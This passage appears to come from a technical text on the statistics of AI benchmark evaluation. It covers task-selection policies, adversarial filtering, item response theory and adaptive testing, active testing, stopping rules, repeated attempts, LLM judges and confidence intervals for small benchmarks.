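Hernández-Orallo illustrates this with a repository of 300 exercises in five clusters. (The printed cluster sizes add up to 290, so at least one number must be wrong.) He draws ten exercises from each cluster and calls this cluster sampling, though the clusters are strata in the terms of the previous section, because all of them enter the test. Since the clusters differ in size, the results need weights. The success rates here are invented:

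| Cluster size | Exercises drawn | Exercises that each one represents | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 6 | 90% |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 70 | 10 | 7 | 80% |
| 110 | 10 | 11 | 70% |
| 30 | 10 | 3 | 40% |

The plain average of the 50 results would have an expected value of 60%, but the system's success rate on all 290 exercises is 70%. Weighting each cluster by its size gives the correct figure.

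Difficulty-driven sampling avoids items that are too easy or too hard for the system being tested, because they reveal little about its ability. In one example, Hernández-Orallo takes 30 of 100 exercises, all from the range of difficulty where results should be most informative. Benchmark makers do something similar when they add harder problems because systems have mastered the old ones.

Suppose a rival of the company's system differs from it only on moderate tasks, where it succeeds 70% of the time instead of 60%. Over all 10,000 tasks, the rival leads by 77% to 74%. If both systems attempt the same 100 random tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 5.3 points, so the evaluator will often miss the three-point lead. On 100 moderate tasks, the lead is ten points and the standard error is 6.7. The evaluator is now much more likely to see which system is better, but the expected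 scores are 70% and 60%, which are not the systems' success rates over all the company's tasks. No weighting can correct the scores, because routine and hard tasks had no chance of selection.

The policy also needs a measure of difficulty. Ideally, every system would do worse on items with higher difficulty values, but Hernández-Orallo considers this requirement too strict in practice. Psychometricians usually call an item difficult if few test takers in a given population solve it.

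### Fourteen selection policies compared

*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, November 2026) is the broadest comparison of policies for selecting test tasks for AI agents. It covers fourteen policies and ten benchmarks, which have 45 to 607 tasks and published results for 12 to 101 agents each. Using the published results, the study compares an agent's success rate on the selected tasks with its rate on the whole benchmark. It also counts the failures among the selected tasks, since developers often run tests to find something to fix.

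None of the fourteen policies uses results from any agent. One is a simple random draw. Seven come from software testing:

- Task length takes the longest task descriptions first.
- Boundary value takes tasks that are extreme in some feature, such as length or the amount of code.
- Category partition sorts tasks into categories by features such as repository, length and the presence of an error trace, then takes one task from each category in turn.
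- Two text-diversity policies pick each new task so that its wording differs as much as possible from that of the tasks already chosen.
- Adaptive random does the same with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text.
- Round robin groups the embeddings into clusters and takes one task from each cluster in turn.

The remaining six policies select the tasks that look hardest. Two calculate difficulty from features of the text, two use a single rating from 1 to 4 given by a language model, and two use a language model's ratings of five separate factors, such as how hard the faulty code is to find. One policy in each pair also spreads its choices over the clusters. For comparison, the team added a policy that, unlike the others, uses other agents' results and gives priority to tasks that about half of those agents solved.

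With 20% of SWE-bench Verified, or 100 tasks, the medians over 13 agents were:

| Policy | Error in the success rate | Failures found | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.3 points | 27.4 | $45 |
| Adaptive random | 2.1 points | 27.4 | $46 |
| Category partition | 1.8 points | 29.0 | $47 |
| Task length | 8.2 points | 34.0 | $59 |
| Round robin | 14.0 points | 40.7 | $57 |
| Tasks that half the other agents solved | 12.6 points | 39.8 | $63 |
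| Difficulty, one rating by a model | 6.6 points | 34.0 | $64 |
| Difficulty, five factors rated by a model | 25.8 points | 53.0 | $80 |

The result for random selection matches what theory predicts. For 100 tasks drawn from 500 and a success rate of about 73%, the standard error is 4.0 points, and the average size of the error is about 0.8 times that, or 3.2 points.

Category partition had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks and beat random selection on seven. For one agent, GPT 5.2 Codex, it cut the cost of running SWE-bench Verified from $225 to $47, with an error of 0.8 points. But on USACO, a set of programming competition problems, its median error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection.

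The way category partition selects tasks may explain such failures. On SWE-bench Verified it forms 89 categories, 30 of which contain a single task. With a budget of 100 tasks, those 30 categories supply 30, although they hold only 6% of the benchmark. The five largest categories hold 35.4% of the benchmark and supply at most ten. Asgari and colleagues then take the plain success rate on the selected tasks, without weighting for the categories' unequal sizes. The policy also takes the longest task in each category first, and long tasks can be harder. Among one group of tasks from the Django web framework, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 15% of the shortest and 50% of the longest. These distortions apparently did little harm on SWE-bench Verified, but on USACO the selected problems were clearly too hard, with 46 failures in 62 tasks compared with 37 in a random draw.

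Category partition's lead also calls for caution because the method has no random step. Its error of 1.8 points comes from one set of 100 tasks, while the figure for random selection is an average over 100 draws. For a typical agent, about one random draw in three would also come within 1.8 points. All 13 agents face the same selected tasks, so their results are not 13 independent trials of the policy. The team's significance test favours category partition over random selection, but it treats all 298 agent-benchmark pairs as independent, and 101 of them come from a single benchmark. Drawing at random within each category and weighting by category size would turn category partition into a stratified sample, with a known standard error and no bias.

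### Why finding failures spoils the estimate

The evidence against using difficulty-based selection to estimate a success rate is much stronger. Random selection was significantly better at this than all six difficulty-based policies. The estimated failure rate is the share of selected tasks that the agent fails, so it is exactly right only if the agent fails the same share of the whole benchmark. The typical agent fails about 27% of SWE-bench Verified. A policy that finds 53 failures in 100 tasks therefore overestimates the failure rate by about 26 points, which is almost exactly the measured error.

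A perfectly representative sample contains failures in the same proportion as the full benchmark, so the agent solves most of its tasks. A developer looking for bugs in the scaffold learns little from the solved tasks.

Selecting tasks by rating five factors was better at finding failures than random selection on all ten benchmarks. The advantage is smaller per dollar than per task, because hard tasks cost more to run. The $80 spent on the 100 selected tasks would pay for about 178 random ones, which would turn up about 49 failures instead of 53. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark in several programming languages, the difficulty-based policy found fewer failures per dollar than random selection did. The policy's main benefit in these two cases is that people have fewer successful runs to sort through.

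### Keeping only the items that models fail

Benchmark makers sometimes select items for difficulty before they publish. In adversarial filtering, they run an existing model on a pool of candidate items and discard those that are easy for it, so the published benchmark is hard by construction.

Suppose systems A, B and C each solve 7,400 of the company's 10,000 tasks, and repeating a task never changes a system's result. The company keeps the 2,600 tasks that A fails. B is a close relative of A and also fails 2,000 of these. C works differently and fails only 1,000.

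| System | Success on all 10,000 tasks | Success on the 2,600 tasks that A fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 0% |
| B | 74% | 23% |
| C | 74% | 62% |

Filtering test items with a model lowers that model's score, and it lowers other models' scores to the extent that they share its weaknesses. Equally good systems then get very different scores.

The filtered score estimates how often a system succeeds on tasks that A fails, not how often it succeeds on the company's work as a whole. C solves 1,600 of the filtered tasks and could solve anywhere from none to all of the other 7,400, so its overall success rate could be anywhere from 16% to 90%. To estimate the overall rate, the company would also have to test a random sample of the discarded tasks, then weight the score on that sample by 74% and the filtered score by 26%.

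Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects with 18 language models on four datasets. Their models were far weaker than today's, but the mechanism does not depend on how strong the models are. They filtered the items with AFLite, an algorithm that trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the items, removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats this until few more can be removed.

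In MNLI, one of the datasets, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After the set was filtered with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

All but the weakest models ranked several places lower on items they had filtered themselves, and none ranked higher. The choice of filter also changed the order of the other models. On MNLI and a similar dataset, part of this was probably noise, because a strong filter left the scores within a range of about ten points, where a few items can change the ranking.

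Filtering also favoured items with doubtful labels. Five people had labelled each MNLI sentence pair, and they agreed less often on the pairs that survived filtering. Agreement was lower still when the filtering model was stronger. Some of these items may be truly hard, but others are ambiguous or mislabelled. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified similarly found serious flaws in most of the items that its o3 model could not reliably solve.

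Benchmark makers can also ask people to write questions that a given model gets wrong. Phang and colleagues found the same pattern in two datasets built this way, but two datasets are limited evidence. On two parts of the ANLI dataset, the model that the writers had tried to fool scored clearly below chance. Filtering with several models would spread the penalty more evenly, but Phang and colleagues point out that it would still favour items with doubtful labels.

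### Item response models and Fisher information

Adversarial filtering gives every system the same hard items. An adaptive test instead chooses items to suit each system, using an item response model, which gives the chance of success from the system's ability and the item's difficulty. A common version is

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination a determines how steeply the chance rises with ability. If a were the same for all items, this would be the additive log-odds model from the first section. For multiple-choice questions, Hernández-Orallo gives a version with a third parameter, the chance of guessing correctly. The chance of success never falls below this value.

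Fisher information measures how much a result on an item narrows down the ability. If P is the chance of success and u is the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is a(u − P). Fisher information is the variance of this slope. Since the variance of a pass-or-fail result is P(1 − P),

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0 has the following values:

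| Ability of the system | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.024 |

A system with ability 3 is almost certain to pass this item, so a pass changes the ability estimate little. The information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of about 11. That takes 20 such items if their difficulty matches the system's ability, but about 455 if the system's ability is three units above their difficulty.

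### The steps of an adaptive test

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the procedure for safety benchmarks, and it is much the same in school testing:

1. The evaluator collects recorded results of many systems and estimates a and b for every item from them.
2. The new system starts with a provisional ability, usually an average one.
3. The program picks the unused item with the most information at that ability.
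4. The system attempts the item, and the program updates the ability estimate.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the test reaches a set number of items or the standard error is small enough.

Suppose the evaluator starts by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system passes the item from the table, and its most probable ability rises from 0 to 0.49. Three items remain. The first has discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0.5, and its information at 0.49 is 0.56. The second has the same discrimination but difficulty −1, which is too easy for this system, so its information is only 0.20. The third has difficulty 0.5 but discrimination of only 0.8, and its information is 0.16. The program picks the first, which has the most information. A pass would raise the ability estimate to 0.87, and a fail would lower it to 0.13.

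The percentage of items passed is useless as a score here because the program keeps choosing items that the system has about an even chance of passing, so weak and strong systems both pass about half. The test's result is the estimated ability, which is an "altitude" in Thorndike's sense and not an "area". To turn it into an expected success rate, the evaluator has to use the model to calculate the chance of success on every item in the population, then average these chances with the intended weights. The accuracy of this rate depends on the accuracy of the model and of the estimates of a and b.

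### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive testing to language models during training, when developers need frequent measurements that take little compute. They estimated item parameters for six benchmarks from the results of 102 models. They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 stages of training.

To separate the effect of scoring by estimated ability from the effect of choosing items adaptively, the experiment compared three methods: a random set of items scored by accuracy, a random set scored by estimated ability, and the full adaptive procedure. It used two measures, both of which are better when lower. The first was the error in predicting a model's rank on one benchmark from its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The second was how much the score fluctuated between stages, relative to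 its overall change.

| Measure | Method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | Random, accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random, ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Adaptive | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | Random, accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random, ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| | Adaptive | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

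With 50 or more items, scoring by ability accounted for most of the improvement in predicting ranks. Choosing items adaptively mainly made the scores steadier. A ten-item adaptive test predicted ranks almost as well as 500 random items scored by accuracy.

The adaptive procedure also selected fewer mislabelled questions. In sets of 100 items from MMLU, a large knowledge test, it included 0.01 on average, compared with 0.75 for random selection. Strong models' correct answers to a mislabelled question are often marked wrong, which lowers the question's estimated discrimination. Because the information formula squares discrimination, the procedure rarely selects such questions. Adversarial filtering tends to keep them because models fail them.

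The team also tried a stopping rule that ended the test once the standard error of the ability estimate was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, one model needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

These results show that adaptive tests are good at ordering models and tracking their progress, but Hofmann and colleagues did not measure how closely the estimated ability predicts a success rate on a population of tasks. Their method also depends on the models used to estimate the item parameters. Items that none of those models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, though some may be harder than others. A new model that is better than all of them quickly reaches these items, whose difficulties the test cannot distinguish. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating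 the parameters regularly, which is a serious practical burden because frontier models improve so fast.

### Active testing

Active testing also favours informative items, but it estimates the ordinary average over the whole pool. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Active Testing* (2021) for cases where running the model takes little effort but finding the correct answers takes a lot, for example because experts have to label medical images. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts where the tested model is likely to be wrong, and the evaluator labels more of those items.

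A plain average of the results would make the model look worse than it is. Kossen and colleagues therefore draw each item at random, with a known chance that depends on the prediction, and weight the results to correct for the unequal chances. With N items in the pool and M to be labelled, the weight of the item drawn at step m is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the chance with which the evaluator picked that item from the N − m + 1 items still unlabelled. If all of these were equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. An item that was three times as likely as that gets a weight of about one-third, as long as M is small compared with N. The correction is a relative of the inverse-probability weights in the previous section, adapted to draws in which the chances change after every result.

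According to *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), these weights work only if the selection is random. They therefore cannot correct policies that always take the highest-scoring items, such as selecting the hardest tasks in Asgari and colleagues' comparison. An evaluator could instead convert the difficulty ratings into selection probabilities and use those to draw items at random.

A simple random sample is also unbiased, so active testing can improve on it only by lowering the variance, as *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes. In practice the evaluator can only predict each item's error. If the evaluator knew the errors in advance and drew each item with probability proportional to its error, every weighted result would be the same, and one item would give the exact average.

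Predictions of failure can be right on average without making the estimate more precise. Suppose the company knows that the chance of failure is 0.10 for routine tasks, 0.40 for moderate ones and 0.80 for hard ones, and draws tasks in proportion to these chances. The sample is then about 23% routine, 46% moderate and 31% hard tasks. After weighting, the estimate is unbiased, but with 100 tasks its standard error is 4.4 points, exactly the same as for a simple random sample. The rare failures on routine tasks carry large weights, which cancels the gain from sampling more of the harder tasks.

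Drawing items in proportion to the square roots of the chances works better, with a standard error of 3.9 points. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of rule, based on the square root of the expected squared error, when the true errors are unknown. In this example, it is still slightly worse than a proportional stratified sample, which has a standard error of 3.8 points.

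Kossen and colleagues had larger gains on image classification, where they mostly estimated a continuous measure of error. To match the precision of random sampling, they needed about a quarter as many labels on the simpler datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has pictures in 100 categories. When a standard image classifier served as its own surrogate, active testing did worse than random sampling, because the classifier was confident about some of its mistakes. A group of separately trained classifiers worked well as the surrogate. The team also gave every item a minimum chance of selection, which keeps any single weight from becoming huge.

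Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use easily obtained predictions again after drawing the test items. They subtract from each result the part that a predicted answer would account for, much like the difference estimator in the previous section. At best, this multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the original estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.8 would then leave 36% of the variance, but a badly chosen correction can increase the variance.

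*Task-CoEvolve* (Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki, 2026) combines selection by difficulty with reweighting. It searches for a better scaffold (which the paper calls a harness) by testing one candidate after another. It is more likely to select tasks that earlier candidates solved about half the time, and it rarely selects tasks that all of them solved. With inverse-probability weights alone, a task with a 2% chance of selection would count as much as 50 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 whenever it was selected.

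To avoid this, they use a difference estimator, with each task's past success rate as the prediction. If earlier candidates always solved the task and the new one does too, the difference is zero and the large weight has no effect, but an unexpected failure would still count heavily.

When the search tested each candidate scaffold on a fifth of the tasks, it found scaffolds that solved 51.7% of all 89 tasks, averaged over two models. A search that used every task each time reached 52.8%, and one that used random subsets without weighting reached 48.4%. The gain over random, unweighted subsets is only about three tasks, so it is modest evidence for the method.

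### When to stop

None of these methods determines how many items to run, which depends on the success rate being measured. To estimate that rate to within 2.5 percentage points with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 1,180 random items if the rate is 74%, but only about 290 if it is 95%. Since the rate is unknown beforehand, a fixed number of items will usually be too large or too small.

Stopping as soon as the results look clear can be misleading. If an evaluator compares two equally good systems at five evenly spaced points during testing, using the usual 5% significance test each time, the chance of finding a "significant" difference at least once is about 14%. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* with a method from clinical trials. The evaluator fixes the number of checks in advance and uses a stricter threshold at each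 one. With five checks, the difference has to exceed about 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96.

The evaluator can then stop for different reasons. A developer who wants to replace a model may stop once the new one is clearly better, or once a worthwhile improvement has become unlikely. Someone who needs a score can stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough. Arviv and colleagues tested this on results from 206 models that process both images and text. Stopping when the interval extended 2.5 points on either side of the score saved 80% of the cost of running the full set of benchmarks.

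*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating an item once its results are precise or stable enough, and stops testing a group of items once the group's overall estimate is precise or stable enough. Every item stays eligible for testing, and users don't have to estimate item parameters beforehand. The items should be in random order, because stopping early would otherwise favour those that came first.

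In nine trials with about 200 items and ten planned attempts at each, the tool would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts. The shortened runs differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Both runs used the same items, so these differences do not include the error from the choice of items.

In *Select, Label, Evaluate*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) stop an active test when the weighted and unweighted averages nearly agree. Across 18 language datasets, active testing reduced the number of labels by up to 95% while staying within 1% of the full result, though no selection method was best in every case. The stopping rule is weak because the two averages can agree by chance long before either is accurate. As printed, the rule also has no minimum number of items, so if the model gets the first item wrong, both averages are zero and the test ends.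 The researchers also describe adding the highest-scoring items at each step. If they did so without a random draw, the weights do not make the estimate unbiased.

Early stopping is riskiest when successes are rare. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 61% chance of failing 50 times in a row, and an evaluator who stops there may conclude that it cannot do the task. To reduce this risk, Pilditch's tool treats the interval as five times its actual width when the measured success rate is below 1%. The nine trials did not test this safeguard because their lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch examined it separately.

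## What a benchmark score converges to, and how fast

A score converges to a value if, for any margin, however small, the chance that the score differs from that value by more than the margin falls towards zero as the evaluator adds items. The value may not be the one the evaluator wants to know, because it depends on both the sampling policy and the estimator, and either can be wrong.

For the company's system, which would succeed at 74% of the 10,000 tasks, five procedures lead to four different limits:

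| Tasks drawn | Average | Value the score converges to |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all tasks | Plain | 74% |
| At random from tasks with automatic tests | Plain | 80% |
| Equal numbers of each kind | Plain | 56.7% |
| Equal numbers of each kind | Weighted by true shares | 74% |
| Hard tasks only | Plain | 20% |

With 900 tasks, the standard error is between 1.3 and 1.5 points for all five scores, so readers can't tell from the error bars that three of them are converging to the wrong values. Repeating the test with fresh items would not help either, because a second sample drawn in the same way converges to the same wrong value.

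A small unbiased sample can therefore be more accurate than a biased one of any size. The plain average of equal draws converges to a score 17.3 points too low. A random sample of seven tasks has a standard error of 16.6 points, so its typical error is slightly smaller. The list without hard tasks leads to an error of six points, and a random sample needs 54 tasks to match that.

### The square-root rule

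In its simplest form, the law of large numbers guarantees convergence if the evaluator draws the items independently and by the same policy throughout, and if the results have a finite average, as scores between 0 and 1 always do. The system and the grader must also stay the same during the test. If a provider updates its model halfway through, the score approaches a mixture of the old and new versions' success rates.

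A short argument shows why the law holds for pass-or-fail items. The variance of the score is s(1 − s)/n, where s is the expected score under the sampling policy. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, says that the chance of missing s by more than d is at most the variance divided by d²:

chance of an error above d ≤ s(1 − s)/(n × d²)

For any fixed d, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as n grows. With 1,000 of the company's tasks, the chance of an error above five points is at most 7.7%, and with 4,000 it is at most 1.9%. These bounds are very cautious, since the actual chance with 1,000 tasks is about 0.03%.

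The speed of convergence follows from the standard error, the square root of s(1 − s)/n. Since n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many items:

| Random tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 points |
| 400 | 2.2 points |
| 1,600 | 1.1 points |
| 6,400 | 0.5 points |

The first 300 extra tasks remove 2.2 points of error, while the last 4,800 remove about half a point. Stratification and better estimators lower every error in the table but don't change the rule. The table leaves out the small reduction in error from never drawing the same task twice.

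### Repeated attempts at the same items

Instead of adding items, an evaluator can run the system several times on each one. As Miller showed, the variance of a score has one part from the selection of items and another from chance in the attempts. With n items and K attempts at each,

variance = (item variance + attempt variance/K)/n

In the running example, the item variance is 0.0504 and the attempt variance is 0.1420. More attempts shrink only the second part. For 100 random tasks this gives:

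| Attempts at each task | Standard error for all 10,000 tasks | Standard error for the 100 tasks themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 2 | 3.5 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Unlimited | 2.2 points | 0 |

The middle column is for generalized accuracy and the last one is for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator who treats ten attempts at 100 tasks as 1,000 independent results would report a standard error of 1.4 points, which is wrong for both kinds of accuracy. Miller recommends averaging the attempts at each task, then calculating the standard error from those averages, which gives the 2.5 points.

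If a new item requires no more resources than another attempt at an existing one, adding items always improves the estimate of generalized accuracy more than adding attempts. With a fixed total of B attempts and K attempts per item, the number of items n is B/K, and the variance is (K × item variance + attempt variance)/B, which rises with K. A thousand attempts give a standard error of 1.4 points when spread over 1,000 items, compared with 2.5 points for ten attempts at each of 100 items.

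Writing and checking a new item often costs far more than a run, however. If it costs as much as c attempts, the variance for a given budget is lowest when

K = √(c × attempt variance/item variance)

With c = 20, the company should run each task seven or eight times.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured how soon extra attempts stop helping. They treat the attempts at one problem as a cluster, like several people from one household in a survey. The design effect then gives the number of independent results that K attempts are worth:

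effective attempts = K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences in difficulty between problems. As K grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. In the running example, ρ is 0.0504/0.1924, or 0.26, so ten attempts give an effective number of about three, and more attempts can never raise it above 3.8.

Bay and Yearick applied this to public records in which other researchers had run two Llama-3 models up to 10,000 times on each problem from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. They estimated ρ at between 0.41 and 0.61, which means that 10,000 attempts at a problem gave about as much information as two independent attempts. They advise evaluators to make about two attempts per problem and use the rest of the budget on more problems.

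This limit applies to what this text calls generalized accuracy, although Bay and Yearick's paper describes it as a limit on estimating "benchmark accuracy". Every further attempt improves an estimate of accuracy on the fixed problems alone. Bay and Yearick's data support this. Across five sessions with a small Llama model on MATH-500, the success rate on a given problem varied little more than chance would produce, so the attempts at it were practically independent.

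The same MATH-500 attempts also show how much the limit depends on the estimator. The model got 27% of its attempts right. Taking its most common answer to each problem raised the score to 45%, where it levelled off after about 64 attempts. Counting a problem as solved if any of the 256 attempts was right gave 88%. Voting converges to the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct, because more votes make that answer more likely to win whether or not it is right.

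### Removing the randomness

Some evaluators try to avoid the attempt variance by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at low temperature. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with one word, and its chances of success on them are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The item variance is 1/12 and the attempt variance 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it passes the same half of the questions on every attempt. The attempt variance disappears, but the item variance rises to 1/4. The total is the same as for a single attempt at the normal temperature, but repeated attempts can no longer reduce it.

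Setting the temperature to zero can also change the value the score converges to. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. Adding more questions at temperature zero would then bring the score closer to 75%, which overstates the model's accuracy at the normal temperature.

For questions with one-word answers, a better method is to read the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer and use it as the score for that question. This removes the attempt variance without changing the model's behaviour. It doesn't work when the model reasons at length before it answers or carries out a task in many steps. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists causes of variation other than sampling: differences in how hardware carries out the calculations, randomness in the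 test environment and the evaluation procedure itself.

### When a language model grades the answers

Many benchmarks use tasks with open-ended answers, such as essays or advice, and have another language model judge them. This adds a source of error that more items cannot reduce. Suppose one judge gives system A half a point more than other judges would because of its style. As items are added, system A's score converges to a value that is half a point too high.

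Anand (*Ask Which, Not How Good*, 2026) used 350,000 judgments to measure how much such preferences matter. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each. The prompts came from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which are benchmarks of open-ended questions. A fourth set, answered by a slightly different group of systems, contained prompts that Anand had selected because systems' scores on them differed widely.

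The analysis divides the variance of the scores into parts for the systems, the items, the judges and their combinations. It then calculates a reliability between 0 and 1, the share of the variance in the systems' average scores that reflects differences between the systems:

reliability = V(system)/(V(system) + error)

error = V(system × item)/items + V(system × judge)/judges + smaller terms

V(system × judge) is the variance from judges favouring particular systems. A judge who is equally strict with every system does not add to it. The smaller terms shrink as the evaluator adds items, but V(system × judge) does not. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability therefore reaches only V(system)/(V(system) + V(system × judge)).

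The usual target for reliability is 0.8. Anand calculated the ceiling for a single judge and the number of judges needed to reach the target with 30 items:

| Items | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
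| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

The nine judges include a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge from a different provider. Anand considers the six current models the better guide to practice, and with only those six, three of the four ceilings are above 0.8. The formula implies a ceiling, but its height depends on which judges the evaluator would consider using. Even with all nine, the Arena-Hard result is uncertain, with a 41% chance that its ceiling is at least 0.8.

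Close to the ceiling, it takes many more items to make up for having fewer judges. On AlpacaEval 2 with the nine-judge panel, one judge needs 153 items to match two judges with 30. On MT-Bench, one judge could not match two judges with any number of items.

Changing the judge's instructions can help more than adding judges. When Anand used MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers instead of a general scoring guide, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers is better gave the highest ceiling, 0.986. That result comes from only 11 systems, but even the low end of its interval, 0.934, is higher than any ceiling in the table.

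Pairwise comparisons are also biased by the order of the answers. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. If an evaluator always showed the new system's answer first, that system's win rate would converge to an inflated value. Running every comparison in both orders balances out this bias.

Reliability also depends on how different the models are. When Anand kept only ten leading models, differences between them accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four item sets. Scores that distinguish a weak model from a strong one may therefore be little use for distinguishing two strong ones.

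Published error bars usually leave out uncertainty in the grading. For *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a test of language-teaching skills, nine models attempted 1,000 tasks three times each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.5%, GPT 5.4 84.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.4%, each plus or minus about 0.7 points. The interval for Opus 4.7 lies just above the other two, which overlap. Edgell and colleagues point out that these intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling tasks. Grading errors, or the considerable disagreement among human teachers about what counts as a good answer, could be as large as the gaps between the top three scores.

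A random sample of human grades can correct for the judge's bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free software package that makes this correction with prediction-powered inference. The method works like the difference estimator used with stratified samples, with the judge's scores as the predictions. If the squared correlation between judge and human scores is 0.4, adding the judge's scores gives about the same precision as having one and a half times as many human grades.

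The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with humans. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, false positives were most common when agreement, by several common measures, was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". A judge can agree closely with people on most answers and still slightly favour one system, and a large sample will make that preference statistically significant.

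### Error bars for small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, relies on the central limit theorem, by which scores from repeated samples follow a bell curve more closely as the samples grow. The approximation can be poor when there are few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that many demanding benchmarks are small. One AIME exam has 15 problems, and MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has 75 competitions.

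The trouble comes from calculating the standard error from the measured score. If a system passes all 20 items, the formula gives the square root of 1 × 0/20, which is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it passes 19, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. Bowyer and colleagues found both problems in published results on a 20-question tool-use test.

They also measured how often the intervals contain the true value by simulating tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items on systems whose true accuracy could be anywhere between 0 and 100%. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer items it did worse.

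The Wilson interval avoids the problem by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the measured score. It includes every rate θ for which the measured score s lies within 1.96 standard errors:

(s − θ)² ≤ 1.96² × θ(1 − θ)/n

Solving this quadratic for θ gives the two ends of the interval. A perfect score on 20 items now gives an interval from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, based on a prior in which all success rates are equally likely. For the same score, it runs from 84% to 99.9%. In their simulations, both kinds of interval contained the true success rate close to 95% of the time, even with small samples.

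An interval's coverage at a particular success rate can differ from its average over all rates. For a system that would pass 95% of all possible items, the exact coverage is the sum of the probabilities of every result whose interval contains 95%. With 20 independently drawn items, the usual interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time, mainly because the system passes all 20 in 36% of tests and the interval then excludes 95%. The Wilson interval contains the true rate 92% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate, contains it 98% of the time but is usually wider than necessary.

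With 100 items and a score of 74%, the choice of interval matters little. The usual interval runs from 65.4% to 82.6%, and Wilson's runs from 64.6% to 81.6%. Miller's formulas, which rest on the central limit theorem, are therefore fine for large benchmarks, and Bowyer and colleagues agree. They deliberately give no minimum sample size because it depends on the case, and they argue that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse on large samples.

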